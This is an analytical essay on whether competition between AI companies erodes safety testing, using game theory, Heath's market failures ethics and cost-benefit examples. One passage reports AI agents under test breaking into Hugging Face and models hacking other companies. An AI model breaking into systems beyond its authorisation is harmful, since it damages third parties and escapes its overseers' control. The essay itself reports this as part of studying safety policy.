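# When competition between AI companies erodes safety: the limits of fair rivalry and the duty of restraint

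## How a race can erode safety, and the two moral questions it raises

A safety-eroding race is a contest to be first in which each competitor gains by spending less time or money on safety than it otherwise would. In artificial intelligence (AI), companies often compete to release a model first. Suppose a company has trained a new model but still has three months of safety tests to run, including tests of whether it would help someone break into computer networks or deceive its operators. A rival is about to release a model of similar ability. The company can release now and keep its customers, or finish the tests and fall three months behind. Waiting costs the company money for no visible return if the tests find nothing, but if they would have found a serious problem, releasing now endangers others, including people who never bought the product.

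Finishing the tests would be an act of restraint, which here means accepting slower development or release, or doing more safety work, even though this weakens one's competitive position. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, calls such races a "risk amplifier" because the pressure to deploy a system before adequate testing makes every other kind of risk more likely and more severe. How much competition actually reduces safety work is a disputed empirical question.

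At the end of 2026 the main frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Elon Musk's xAI competes with them, and Chinese makers such as Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not far behind. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report, counts twelve models released by the four large American companies between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 in the year up to then. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists three flagships released within nine days: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th. Which company is ahead depends on the measure. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence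 Index, an independent scorecard. But Gemini 4 Carbon came first in a mid-November ranking by users' blind votes, reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), with a score of 1,526, about 40 points above the best Chinese models. By 26 November Parekh (2026), in the commentator's newsletter *AI*, rated Anthropic and OpenAI exactly level. Because a lead can last only days, a three-month wait is long for a company in this race.

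### Why rivals may refuse to cooperate

Few people think that a company wrongs its rival by beating it to market, even when the rival suffers badly for it. The philosopher Joseph Heath explains why this is surprising in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007). He argues that much of everyday morality exists to keep people out of collective action problems, in which each person does what is best for himself and everyone ends up worse off than if all had acted differently. A passenger who leaves a newspaper on the subway seat saves himself the walk to a bin, but when all the passengers do it, they all ride in a dirty car. Competition creates the same kind of problem, and society deliberately leaves it unsolved.

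Price competition shows how a race can leave every competitor worse off. Suppose two sellers charge a high price, split the customers between them, and both have unsold goods at the end of the day. One lowers the price a little and sells everything. The other has to follow, and the cuts go on until neither has stock left over. Both now earn less than before and would have done better to leave the price alone, yet competition law in many countries forbids them to agree to do so. Society wants them to compete because people outside the contest gain from it. Buyers pay less, exchanges take place that the high price had prevented, and everyone else can learn from the resulting prices how scarce things are. Heath observes that the owner of a petrol station therefore need not ask, before cutting his price, how he would like it if the station across the street did the same to him. This exception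 to the golden rule is narrow, and it is justified by the benefit to outsiders.

Economists describe part of that gain as efficiency. A state of affairs is Pareto efficient when nobody can be made better off without making someone worse off. Rawls (1999) explains in *A Theory of Justice* that competitive prices lead to such a state under very special conditions, which seldom if ever hold in full. A market failure is a condition, such as hidden information, under which profit-seeking does not lead to efficiency. Heath gives the example of Hungary in 1994, where some paprika makers added ground-up old paint, much of it lead-based, to improve the spice's colour. Buyers could not see the difference, so honest makers lost business to dishonest ones, and the practice spread until officials had to remove paprika from the country's shops.

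Another market failure is unpriced harm to outsiders, which economists call a negative externality. Rawls's example is an industry that damages the natural environment. The industry does not pay for the damage, so its goods sell for less than they cost society to produce. The same could be true of an AI model sold before its tests are complete, because the company would collect the revenue while strangers carried part of the risk, which the price would not include.

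When harm to outsiders is unpriced, a company that shifts costs onto them can sell sooner or more cheaply than one that bears the costs itself, and its rivals come under pressure to do the same. The result can be a race to the bottom, a collective action problem in which each party's response worsens the outcome and strengthens everyone's incentive to respond the same way again. Heath illustrates the pattern with runners who train three hours a day until someone trains four, and then five. Training is on the whole good for the runners and gives spectators a better race, but steroids spread through a sport by the same mechanism and ruin the athletes' health. Safety testing could shrink in the same way, from three months to two and then to one, without any company wanting that result. Heath calls a rivalry healthy when the benefits to outsiders exceed what the competitors lose by competing.

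### Two versions of the race

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of the release decision. In both, two companies choose at the same time, and neither can hold the other to an agreement. Each pair of numbers shows an outcome's value to the two companies, with the row company's value first. Higher numbers are better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

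| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Company races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival waits, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by waiting. If the rival races, the company gets 2 by racing and 1 by waiting. Racing therefore gets the company more, whatever it believes about the rival. If *p* is the chance that the rival waits, the company gets an average of 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* by waiting and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* by racing, a difference of 1 at every value of *p*. The same reasoning applies to the rival, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both waited.

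An assurance game differs in one respect. Each party prefers restraint if the other restrains itself, and prefers racing only if the other races.

| Assurance game | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Company races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A company might have these preferences because it fears an accident that would ruin the whole industry, or because its managers care about safety and would gladly test for longer if they could do so without losing the market to a rival. Restraint is now worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. A company should therefore wait if it thinks its rival will probably wait, and race if it thinks its rival will probably race, even though it likes mutual restraint best.

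The figure of one half comes from the numbers in the table. Compared with racing, waiting gains a company 1 if its rival also waits and loses it 1 if its rival races, so the possible gain and loss are equal. If waiting alone were worth 0 instead of 1, perhaps because customers who leave do not come back, waiting would be the better choice only if the company thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to wait.

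This distinction goes back to the economist Amartya Sen's (1967) article on saving and investment for the future, *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*. Sen called the many-person prisoner's dilemma the "isolation paradox" and contrasted it with the "assurance problem". As Hammond (2008) restates them in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, defecting in the isolation paradox is better for each player whatever the rest do, although everyone would prefer that all cooperate. In the assurance problem, cooperating is a player's best reply if all the others cooperate; otherwise defecting is better.

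Mutual restraint becomes more fragile as the number of competitors grows, because all of them have to hold back. Suppose that a company faces three rivals, that the numbers in the assurance table apply, and that a single racing rival is enough to spoil the benefit of waiting. The company then needs a better than even chance that all three will hold back. If the rivals decide independently and are equally likely to hold back, the chance for each must be above about 79 percent, since 0.79 cubed is about one half. Real companies watch and copy one another, so independence is a crude assumption and the 79 percent figure is only illustrative.

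Rawls adopted the distinction in section 42 of his book and credited Sen with it. For Rawls, the isolation problem arises whenever people's separately rational decisions lead to a result worse for everyone than some other course, and the task is to find the binding collective undertaking that would be best for all. In the assurance problem, each person's willingness to contribute depends on the contribution of the others, and the task is to convince everyone that the others are keeping the agreement. Rawls insisted that selfishness is not the only reason collective arrangements are needed, and that even just people would want assurance before doing their part. Manolatos (2018) points out in *Rawlsian Stability and the Hazards of Envy* that Rawls returned to the two problems later in the book, when he asked what might make a just society unstable. Some citizens may shirk because they expect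 to enjoy the benefits of the scheme anyway, and others because they suspect that their neighbours are shirking.

An early release may have either motive behind it, and an observer would find it hard to tell which, but the two games need different remedies. In the assurance game, the companies lack only assurance, which is good reason to believe that the others will restrain themselves too. Assurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that feels certain its rival will wait can race and collect 4. The payoffs themselves have to change. With the numbers above, a penalty of more than 1 for each company that races would be enough.

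Which of the two models fits AI depends partly on how much the companies themselves stand to lose. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) addresses the worry that if one company slows down, a rival will press ahead. It models two profit-seeking firms that continually choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm's technology is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Of the two patterns, racing and pacing themselves, only racing can last when that risk is low. Either can last when the risk is intermediate, much as in an assurance game, and only pacing can last when it is high. These are theorems about two idealised firms, and nobody knows which level of risk describes the real industry. But they show that competitors who care only about profit are not necessarily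 in a prisoner's dilemma.

### The people missing from the tables

Both tables show what the outcomes are worth to two companies but leave out the people whom an unsafe AI model would endanger. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge the same gap in their model, where a disaster counts only as lost profit. They note that firms would find it easier to keep to a safe pace if they also counted losses to society.

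The prisoner's dilemma table leaves out the public, which matters for the ethics. The same table could describe two petrol stations in a price war, with "race" meaning "cut the price". Buyers like it best when both stations cut their prices, which is the outcome worth 2 to each seller, and mutual restraint would be a cartel. In a safety-eroding race, the outcome worth 2 to each company may be the worst of the four for everyone else. So proving that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, and would all be better off going slower, doesn't by itself show that anything is wrong. Mutual restraint isn't necessarily good for outsiders either, since some may be waiting for a medicine or a cheaper service that a better model would bring sooner. Judging the race would require a third number in every cell, for the public, and people disagree about what it should be.

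Business rivals may treat one another in ways that would be unkind or worse elsewhere, because outsiders benefit from the competition. The first moral question is whether this permission extends to a race that erodes safety, in which outsiders also bear a serious risk. It is not obvious that it does, or how large the benefits to outsiders would have to be if it did.

The second question is whether a company's duty of restraint lapses when its rivals race. The duty of restraint is a company's moral duty not to compete by imposing serious risk on people outside the market. It lapses if it ends because others do not keep theirs, so that ignoring it is no longer wrong. The arithmetic of the assurance game cannot settle this question, because it gives only the point at which restraint stops being in the company's interest. People are often obliged to act against their own interests, for example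 by keeping a promise at a loss. A rival's conduct can still affect the duty in another way, since one company's three months of testing may make strangers hardly any safer if an equally dangerous model is already on sale.

Someone might answer the two questions differently, holding that the race as a whole is morally impermissible but that no single company has to fall behind on its own while the others carry on. For someone who thinks the race is ordinary competition and fully permissible, the question of whether one company must hold back alone hardly arises, because on that view companies have no duty of restraint.

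## The view that the race is ordinary, beneficial competition

Some people regard the AI race as ordinary competition. On this view, a company that hurries a model to market is like a baker who opens an hour before the baker across the road. Customers gain, the slower rival has no grounds for complaint, and the law deals with any harm the product causes.

### Why a market might not need morality

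The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier put the idea in its purest form in *No Need for Morality* (1982). Like Heath, he held that morality exists to keep people out of outcomes that are worse for everyone. He argued that it is unnecessary in a perfectly competitive market, because the outcome is Pareto efficient even though everyone pursues his own advantage. A price war hurts the sellers but helps their buyers, and Gauthier's claim concerns both together. He set strict conditions, including that nobody uses force or fraud and that no trade harms third parties. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he wrote that morality arises from market failure.

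The economist Milton Friedman reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He argued that a manager works for the shareholders. If the manager spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify, he is spending other people's money on a public purpose, which amounts to levying a tax without having been elected. He should make as much money as he can within the law and ethical custom, and without deception. By the same reasoning, the head of an AI company who pays for three months of tests that neither the law nor customers require is taxing the shareholders. Friedman accepted that pollution does harm, but he thought the government should decide how much of it to allow.

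In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), the business writer Albert Carr compared business to poker, where a bluff is not a lie because everyone at the table expects bluffing. He argued that business people may plan their strategy with only profit in mind, as long as they obey the law.

None of these arguments shows that a company may endanger bystanders. Gauthier assumes that bystanders are not harmed, and Friedman leaves such harms largely to the government. Carr's comparison of business to poker covers only people who chose to play, which excludes a patient whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack. Heath thinks this tradition is right about something important, that markets turn some vices into virtues, but that writers such as Gauthier go too far when they conclude that markets need no moral restraint. Baily (2014), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality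 of Competition*, disputes Heath's view that competition has a separate morality and argues that ordinary morality already permits competitive acts. If Baily is right, a company needs no special exemption to beat its rival to market, and it is still bound by the ordinary rules against endangering strangers.

### Falling prices and the cost of delay

The view has better evidence in AI than the poker analogy, and much of it concerns prices. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on a broad test of academic knowledge. The price fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments in which companies measure use) in November 2022 to seven cents by October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling by a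 factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

Rivalry also gives more people access to AI. Meta's assistant Muse has a free basic version and more capable versions at $20 and $100 a month. *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Muse's success compelled OpenAI to unveil a competing product, Dots.

Prices fell while companies competed, but the price figures don't show how much of the fall competition caused. Chips improved over the same years, and researchers learned to get the same performance from smaller models. Competition is probably the best explanation for why buyers received so much of the saving. The figures also cover companies catching up with an ability that already existed, whereas companies in a safety-eroding race compete to be first with a new one. Companies could keep cutting prices for existing abilities while all of them spent longer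 testing new ones. A defender of the race can fairly reply that today's cheap models descend from earlier expensive ones, so slowing the frontier would eventually delay cheap models too, which is a real drawback.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed this loss in an August 2026 essay, which Axios (2026) summarised as arguing that concerns about AI are understandable but often overlook the potential benefits. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, criticise the investor Marc Andreessen for the blunter suggestion that any slowing of AI is akin to murder. The comparison leaves out the distinction most people draw between failing to help and doing harm. A drug company that spends another year on trials does not kill its future patients, as it would if it sold them poison. But real people do lose from a delay, and they are easy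 to forget because nobody can name them.

A company deciding whether to delay a release for testing should count the benefits lost by waiting, but those benefits do not always justify releasing sooner. Suppose that a new model would save 4,000 lives a year, so a three-month delay would mean 1,000 fewer lives saved. If the tests have a 1 percent chance of finding and preventing a fault that would kill 200,000 people, they save 2,000 lives on average, and the company should wait. If the chance is only a quarter of 1 percent, they save 500, and the company should release. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones for a frontier model.

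The harms of delay are also smaller when only one company waits. Its customers can use other models in the meantime, so they lose only the new model's advantages over its rivals. Because releases are so frequent, a close substitute may soon appear, whereas an industry-wide slowdown would delay the substitutes too. The appeal to the victims of delay is therefore a stronger objection to a general slowdown than to one company finishing its tests.

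### Safety as something to sell

Companies might not have to choose between testing and winning if customers reward safety. Zuckerberg made this argument in a post on X on 15 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom* quotes him as writing that people won't want agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, if these "don't do what they ask". He argued that companies therefore have a strong incentive to improve alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and what people want from it, and that any company that neglects it will fall behind. Companies also face legal liability if their models cause harm, he said. His example was Muse, which Meta held back for several months to work on safety and security without asking its rivals to wait. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, made a similar argument at a conference. ETV Bharat's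 *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports him as saying that companies should not release products they are not confident are safe, and that market pressure would hold them accountable.

Muse went to the top of Apple's App Store after its delayed release, so the wait evidently did not ruin it. The explanation for the delay comes from Zuckerberg himself, and nobody knows how the product would have done if released earlier. Still, the incentive he describes is plausible for a personal assistant, because users notice when it deletes their files or sends their messages to the wrong person, and they cancel their subscriptions.

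Customers pay for reliability that they can observe and that affects them, but they have much less reason to pay for a lower risk of harm to strangers. Alignment in Zuckerberg's sense can even make that harm worse, since a model that helps a criminal break into a network is doing what its user wants. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* notes that the agents were running on an unreleased research model. Customers could not punish OpenAI by dropping that model, because none had bought it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, head of the safety charity Future of Life Institute, pointed to at least three occasions when AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies.

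Customers and legal liability can each give a company a financial reason to test its product. Suppose that finishing the tests costs a company $30 million in lost sales and prevents, on average, $10 million of harm to its customers and $100 million of harm to strangers. Society gains $110 million for $30 million, but customers who know about the tests will pay at most $10 million more for the safer product. Even if they pay that much, without liability the company loses $20 million by testing. If the company expects to pay in court for a share *s* of the harm to strangers, testing is profitable when 10 + 100*s* exceeds 30, that is, when *s* is above one fifth. If customers cannot tell whether the company ran the tests and so pay nothing extra, *s* must be above three tenths.

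Zuckerberg's argument therefore depends mainly on liability. Liability can be effective. In August 2026, for example, Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. But by then those products had been on the market for many years. Victims of an AI-assisted attack may also never learn which model the attacker used, and a company cannot fully pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

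Kenneth Arrow, one of the economists who proved that competitive markets are efficient under ideal conditions, accepted that the pursuit of profit often serves society well. But in *Social Responsibility and Economic Efficiency* (1973) he argued that maximising profits is inefficient where markets fail, for example because pollution is unpriced or the seller knows much more about the product than the buyer. The early release of an AI model may similarly create unpriced risks, and outsiders may not know which tests the company skipped. Arrow compared regulation, taxes, liability and codes of ethics as remedies, rather than simply relying on managers' consciences, and warned that a firm can gain by breaking a code that the others keep. His argument undermines the claim that profit-seeking is enough, but leaves open which remedy to use.

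### Whom a slowdown protects

Many critics of a slowdown doubt the motives of its advocates. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", or slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) collected objections from smaller developers. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models, backed by the United Arab Emirates, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. He argues that whoever has the strongest model during an industry-wide freeze will dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, says that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few companies with the most computing power, capital and distribution.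 Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, warns that the rivals of entrenched firms end up selling themselves or closing.

Zuckerberg also objects on political grounds. In an interview covered in The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is 'quite dangerous'*, he said he worries much more about a small number of companies or people controlling something so capable. The newsletter Platformer had criticised his August essay for redefining AI safety as a question of how power is distributed. Wide distribution limits the power of any one owner, but it does not protect against a system that none of its owners can control.

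Some people who doubt that the race does much good also suspect that a slowdown would favour the leading companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the large AI companies' request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Fudenberg and Koh cite the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz as critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. In the podcast *Ben Horowitz*, Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discuss the danger of a handful of companies dominating AI, and Horowitz defends open models, which anyone can download, as critical for security, innovation and competition. Doctorow, by contrast,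 regards the AI boom as a historic investment bubble, according to Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026) in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, a podcast about his book of that name.

Whether a pause would favour the leading firms depends on its design. A freeze on everyone keeps Bellamy's institute six months behind, but a rule that stops only whoever is ahead lets it catch up. The pacing pattern in Fudenberg and Koh's model resembles the second kind of rule. The leading firm advances a chosen distance beyond current safety knowledge, then pauses until either that knowledge or its rival catches up, while the firm behind keeps going at full speed.

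Safety requirements with a high fixed cost favor large companies, which can spread the cost over far more sales. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate its work. A rule that required every developer to spend $200 million a year on outside evaluation would drive most newcomers out of the market. Lawmakers could reduce that effect by scaling the requirement to the model's abilities, so that a small company with a weak model would have little to do.

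The critics have interests of their own. Bellamy and Frosst work for developers that are behind, and Zuckerberg's company was catching up quickly. In October he told the *Financial Times* that Meta had reached the frontier, and Forlini reports that he again rejected a coordinated slowdown. An interested party can be right, whether it leads or follows, but its interest is a reason to check its claims.

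### What remains of the case

These objections still leave a presumption in favour of competition. Anyone who wants to stop a company from releasing a better or cheaper product needs a good reason, and protecting its rivals' sales does not count. Serious risk to outsiders can count if the product's price does not reflect that risk and the company is unlikely to have to pay damages later. The presumption is strong for a writing assistant slightly better than those on sale, but much weaker for a model that may be able to break into computer networks and whose maker has not finished testing for that ability.

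It is also still reasonable to be suspicious of restraint that suits the leading companies. Before accepting a proposed slowdown, one can ask whether it would bind the leader at least as tightly as its followers, and whether the leader would still want it if it were in second place. A company that slows down alone gives less cause for suspicion, since the delay hurts it and helps its rivals. Even Zuckerberg approves of companies slowing down on their own. According to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, he holds that each company has both the responsibility and the incentive to do so when safety requires it. He and defenders of a duty of restraint disagree about how often a company has the responsibility without the incentive.

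## The view that winning by shifting risk is not fair competition

Joseph Heath's market failures approach to business ethics holds that companies may compete hard but may not profit from market failures, even when the law allows it. A company may win customers by making a better product, but not by leaving someone else to bear part of its costs. On this view, an AI company competes fairly when it takes a rival's customers with a more accurate model, but not when it takes them by skipping tests that protect third parties, even if the release is legal and its users are pleased.

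### What competition licenses

Heath grants competitors a "selective exemption" from everyday morality. In a review of Heath's *Ethics for Capitalists*, Pouryousefi (2023) treats this exemption as central to Heath's position. The exemption is justified by the benefit to outsiders, so it covers only methods that produce such a benefit. For example, a petrol station may lower its price to take its neighbour's customers, but it may not damage its neighbour's hoses to do so.

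A runner who trains harder and a runner who takes steroids have the same motive, and both put pressure on other runners to follow. They differ only in their results, so Heath looks at methods. He concludes that a contest stays healthy because its rules keep competitors to useful methods, and that competitors' good intentions contribute little.

The Hungarian paprika makers who added lead paint to their spice likewise wanted only to sell more than their rivals. Heath classes this as exploiting an information asymmetry, where one side of a deal knows something important that the other does not. Their competition would have served buyers well if they had grown redder peppers instead.

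Heath, writing in 2007 about competition in general, calls an arms race the most clear-cut example of a race to the bottom, because each side's response gives the other more reason to arm. The comparison fits AI companies that cut testing because their rivals did, but companies that respond to a rival's better research by improving their own are closer to the runners who train.

Heath set out the approach again in *Ethics for Capitalists* (2023). As Mejia and Mass (2024), in *Joseph Heath’s Ethics for Capitalists*, explain, he borrows a division from the ethics of war, which asks when a war is just and, separately, how soldiers may fight in it. Heath asks when a market is justified and how people may behave inside it. Inside it, they may follow their own interests without reservation when they decide how much to make or buy, what price to charge or pay, and whether to change the conditions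 of supply, for example by producing more efficiently. They also have four obligations, one for each of what Heath considers the main sources of market failure:

- They must avoid collusion, price fixing and other anti-competitive practices, and hold back where they have market power.
- They must avoid, or at least minimise, negative externalities, the harms to outsiders that prices leave out.
- They must not create or exploit information asymmetries.
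- They must not behave in ways that make contracts more costly, even if the law allows it.

Heath's earlier book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014) gives a longer list of duties, including two that matter in AI: not to erect barriers that keep newcomers out, and not to oppose regulation that corrects market imperfections. In his 2007 article, Heath called such opposition doubly unethical, because a firm first exploits a market failure and then spends money to keep it in place. His example was the oil industry's fight against the ban on leaded petrol.

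All these duties go beyond obeying the law, which Heath regards as a blunt instrument. A food company may advertise a product as "now fat free" although it never contained fat. The claim is true and hard to prohibit, but it works only by misleading people. Lawmakers would find it even harder to list in advance every test a new AI model needs. Heath thinks managers are usually best placed to tell whether they have lowered a cost or moved it onto someone else.

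### Five ways to get ahead in AI

Better research is the easiest kind of competition to call fair. Suppose a company finds a training method that makes its model more accurate with the same computing power. Its rivals lose customers, but only because those customers now have something better. If the method also makes the model better at breaking into computer networks, the research is still fair, but the company has more to test before release.

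Lower prices are fair when they come from lower costs. They are suspect if a company sells at a loss to drive out smaller developers and then raises its prices, because it is then using market power. A price may also be low because the company spent less on safety, in which case other people bear the added risk.

A faster release is also fair if the testing is equal. A company that hires more testers, or automates part of their work, might finish three months of tests in one month. It has made safety testing faster and deserves the lead. But testing is equal only if it gives as much assurance about the new model as the old tests gave about the old one. If the new model can do more damage, a company that repeats last year's tests has in effect tested less.

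A faster release can be unfair when it comes from less testing. Heath lists threats to safety, along with pollution and congestion, among the harms that firms can push onto others. Some tests are useless, and dropping them is a real saving. A company can't always know beforehand which tests those are, but it can ask whether it would still drop a test if it had to pay for all the harm the test might prevent. If it wouldn't, the saving comes from shifting risk onto other people.

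A company that publishes its good test results and hides the bad ones can take customers from a more honest rival, as a merchant can by coloring paprika with paint. The company also fails to warn other developers, whose models may have the same fault. It can have good reasons not to publish everything, since a detailed account of a weakness may help attackers, but it can still warn regulators and other developers privately.

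Heath is more lenient about dishonesty than this verdict suggests. Mejia and Mass report that he permits it in sales unless it damages trust so badly that buyers and sellers stop trading. They find this rule too weak, because a customer can object to a salesman's lie even if the market carries on. Concealing a failed safety test would probably break even Heath's rule, because buyers who learned of it would have reason to distrust every company's safety reports. Honest companies would then struggle to sell safety at all.

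The same company can do several of these things in one month, so the approach doesn't lead to a single verdict on the AI race. A company could give up the last two methods and still compete on research, price and the speed of its testing. The fall in AI prices can therefore help justify those two methods only if they helped cause it. Whether private companies should compete at all to build the most dangerous systems is a different question, mainly for those who write the market's rules.

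### Waste and danger

A race can be wasteful without endangering anyone. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models firms racing to make a discovery when only the first to succeed is rewarded. The more a firm spends, the sooner it is likely to succeed, and its chance of winning depends on how much it spends relative to its rivals. Loury showed that such firms can spend more than is good for society. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz analysed similar races in 1980.

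Suppose two companies are competing for a $6 billion prize for a discovery that would take either of them, working alone, a year on average. If both work on it independently, the first success comes after six months on average, and each has an even chance of winning, worth $3 billion. Now one company doubles its effort at an extra cost of $800 million. This raises its chance of winning to two-thirds, worth $4 billion, and lowers its rival's to one-third, worth $2 billion. The $1 billion it gains is more than the extra cost, but all of that gain comes from its rival. The public gets the discovery after four months on average instead of six.

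The rival can then win back its $1 billion by doubling its own effort, which it too will find worth the $800 million cost. The companies are now level again, but together they have spent an extra $1.6 billion, and the discovery arrives after three months on average. If those three months are worth less than $1.6 billion to everyone else, the extra effort was a waste.

This contest is unhealthy by Heath's general definition, because the competitors lose more than outsiders gain. Yet neither company has broken any of his four obligations. Both spent their own money on research, and the losses fall on investors who chose to take part. A smaller prize might be a sensible remedy, but neither company has wronged anybody. Companies in a safety-eroding race can waste money in the same way, but they also put risk on people who never agreed to bear it.

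*What's the Point of Efficiency?* (Endörfer and Larue, 2022) explains the two terms economists use for this difference. A pecuniary externality is a loss someone suffers through a change in prices, as when a better product takes a rival's customers. A nonpecuniary externality reaches people outside the market, as pollution does. Heath's approach forbids only the second kind, because only that kind is a market failure.

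Endörfer and Larue object that losses of the first kind can also be terrible. They imagine Ann, who grows red apples and has no savings. Blue apples come into fashion, the price of red ones collapses, and Ann starves, although the market has worked perfectly. A translator who loses her livelihood to a cheap and thoroughly tested AI model could be in a similar position. Under Heath's approach, the state may help such people through taxes and benefits, but the company has no duty to spare them. This is a reason to think the approach is incomplete, but it doesn't weaken the case against a release that fails even this undemanding test.

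### Adding up an early release

The value of a release to a company can differ greatly from its value to everyone together. Suppose a company earns $2 billion by releasing a model before its tests are complete, and $1.5 billion of this would otherwise have gone to its rivals. Users gain $1 billion from having the model sooner. Skipping the remaining tests adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion, so the added risk has an expected cost of $10 billion.

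| Who is affected | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| The company | +$2 billion |
| Its rivals | −$1.5 billion |
| Its users | +$1 billion |
| Everyone exposed to the added risk | −$10 billion |
| **Total** | **−$8.5 billion** |

The company counts only the first line. Even if the company is worth $1 trillion and the disaster would destroy it too, a 1 in 10,000 chance of that loss costs its shareholders $100 million on average, which still leaves them $1.9 billion ahead.

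Without the added risk, the early release would be worth $1.5 billion to everyone combined. It breaks even if it raises the risk by 0.0015 percentage points, or about one chance in 67,000, because the expected loss is then also $1.5 billion. An increase of 0.001 percentage points would leave a net gain of $500 million, while an increase of 0.1 percentage points would leave a net loss of $98.5 billion. Whether the release is a net benefit depends mostly on a probability that nobody knows how to measure. A careful expert could defend any of these three figures for a frontier model, and some would say that current models add no such risk.

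The other inputs are also debatable. The $100 trillion is roughly the world's annual output, which is too little for a disaster that kills billions and far too much for a serious but limited attack on computer networks. The benefit to users could be larger than $1 billion, though it would have to reach $9.5 billion to cancel the loss. An earlier release might also reduce other risks, for example by helping programmers fix vulnerable software. And if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, one company's early release adds less risk.

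Using the average loss treats one chance in 10,000 of losing $100 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. Many people would pay more than the average loss to avoid ruin, as they do when they insure their houses, and on that view the $10 billion figure is too low.

The total also sets one person's gains against another's losses, which strict Pareto efficiency doesn't allow. Moriarty (2019) argues in *On the Origin, Content, and Relevance of the Market Failures Approach* that Heath speaks of Pareto efficiency but often relies on a looser standard, Kaldor–Hicks efficiency. A change meets that standard if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they do. In Moriarty's example, one person goes from 10 units of welfare to 20 while another goes from 15 to 14. The total rises from 25 to 34, but the second person is worse off.

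A positive total therefore can't show that an early release wrongs nobody. When the added risk is 0.001 percentage points, the total is positive, but strangers bear an average loss of $1 billion without compensation. Heath justifies markets by appealing to terms that people can reasonably accept. Pouryousefi objects that Heath says too little about whether people do accept those terms, or about whose voices count. These questions are harder to answer for AI than for the paprika market, because many of the people a disaster would affect live in countries with no say over how American or Chinese companies compete.

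### When several things are wrong at once

Several philosophers doubt that Heath's obligations can guide anyone in a real market. They rely on the theory of the second best, a theorem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. A perfectly competitive market is efficient if it meets certain conditions, such as full information and no unpriced harm. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that a market that fails several of these conditions does not necessarily improve when it meets one more of them, because one failure may be offsetting another.

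Moriarty uses energy policy as an example. Suppose a government subsidises coal, oil and natural gas, so that people use too much of them compared with solar power. Removing one of the subsidies would correct one failure. But the government might do more good by adding a subsidy for solar power, even though the market would then depart from the ideal in another way.

In *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, Steinberg (2017) uses the theorem to argue against Heath. He argues that real markets don't meet the conditions for perfect competition, and that when some conditions are unmet, meeting as many of the others as possible doesn't produce the most efficient result. He concludes that Heath's approach can't provide substantive ethical guidance.

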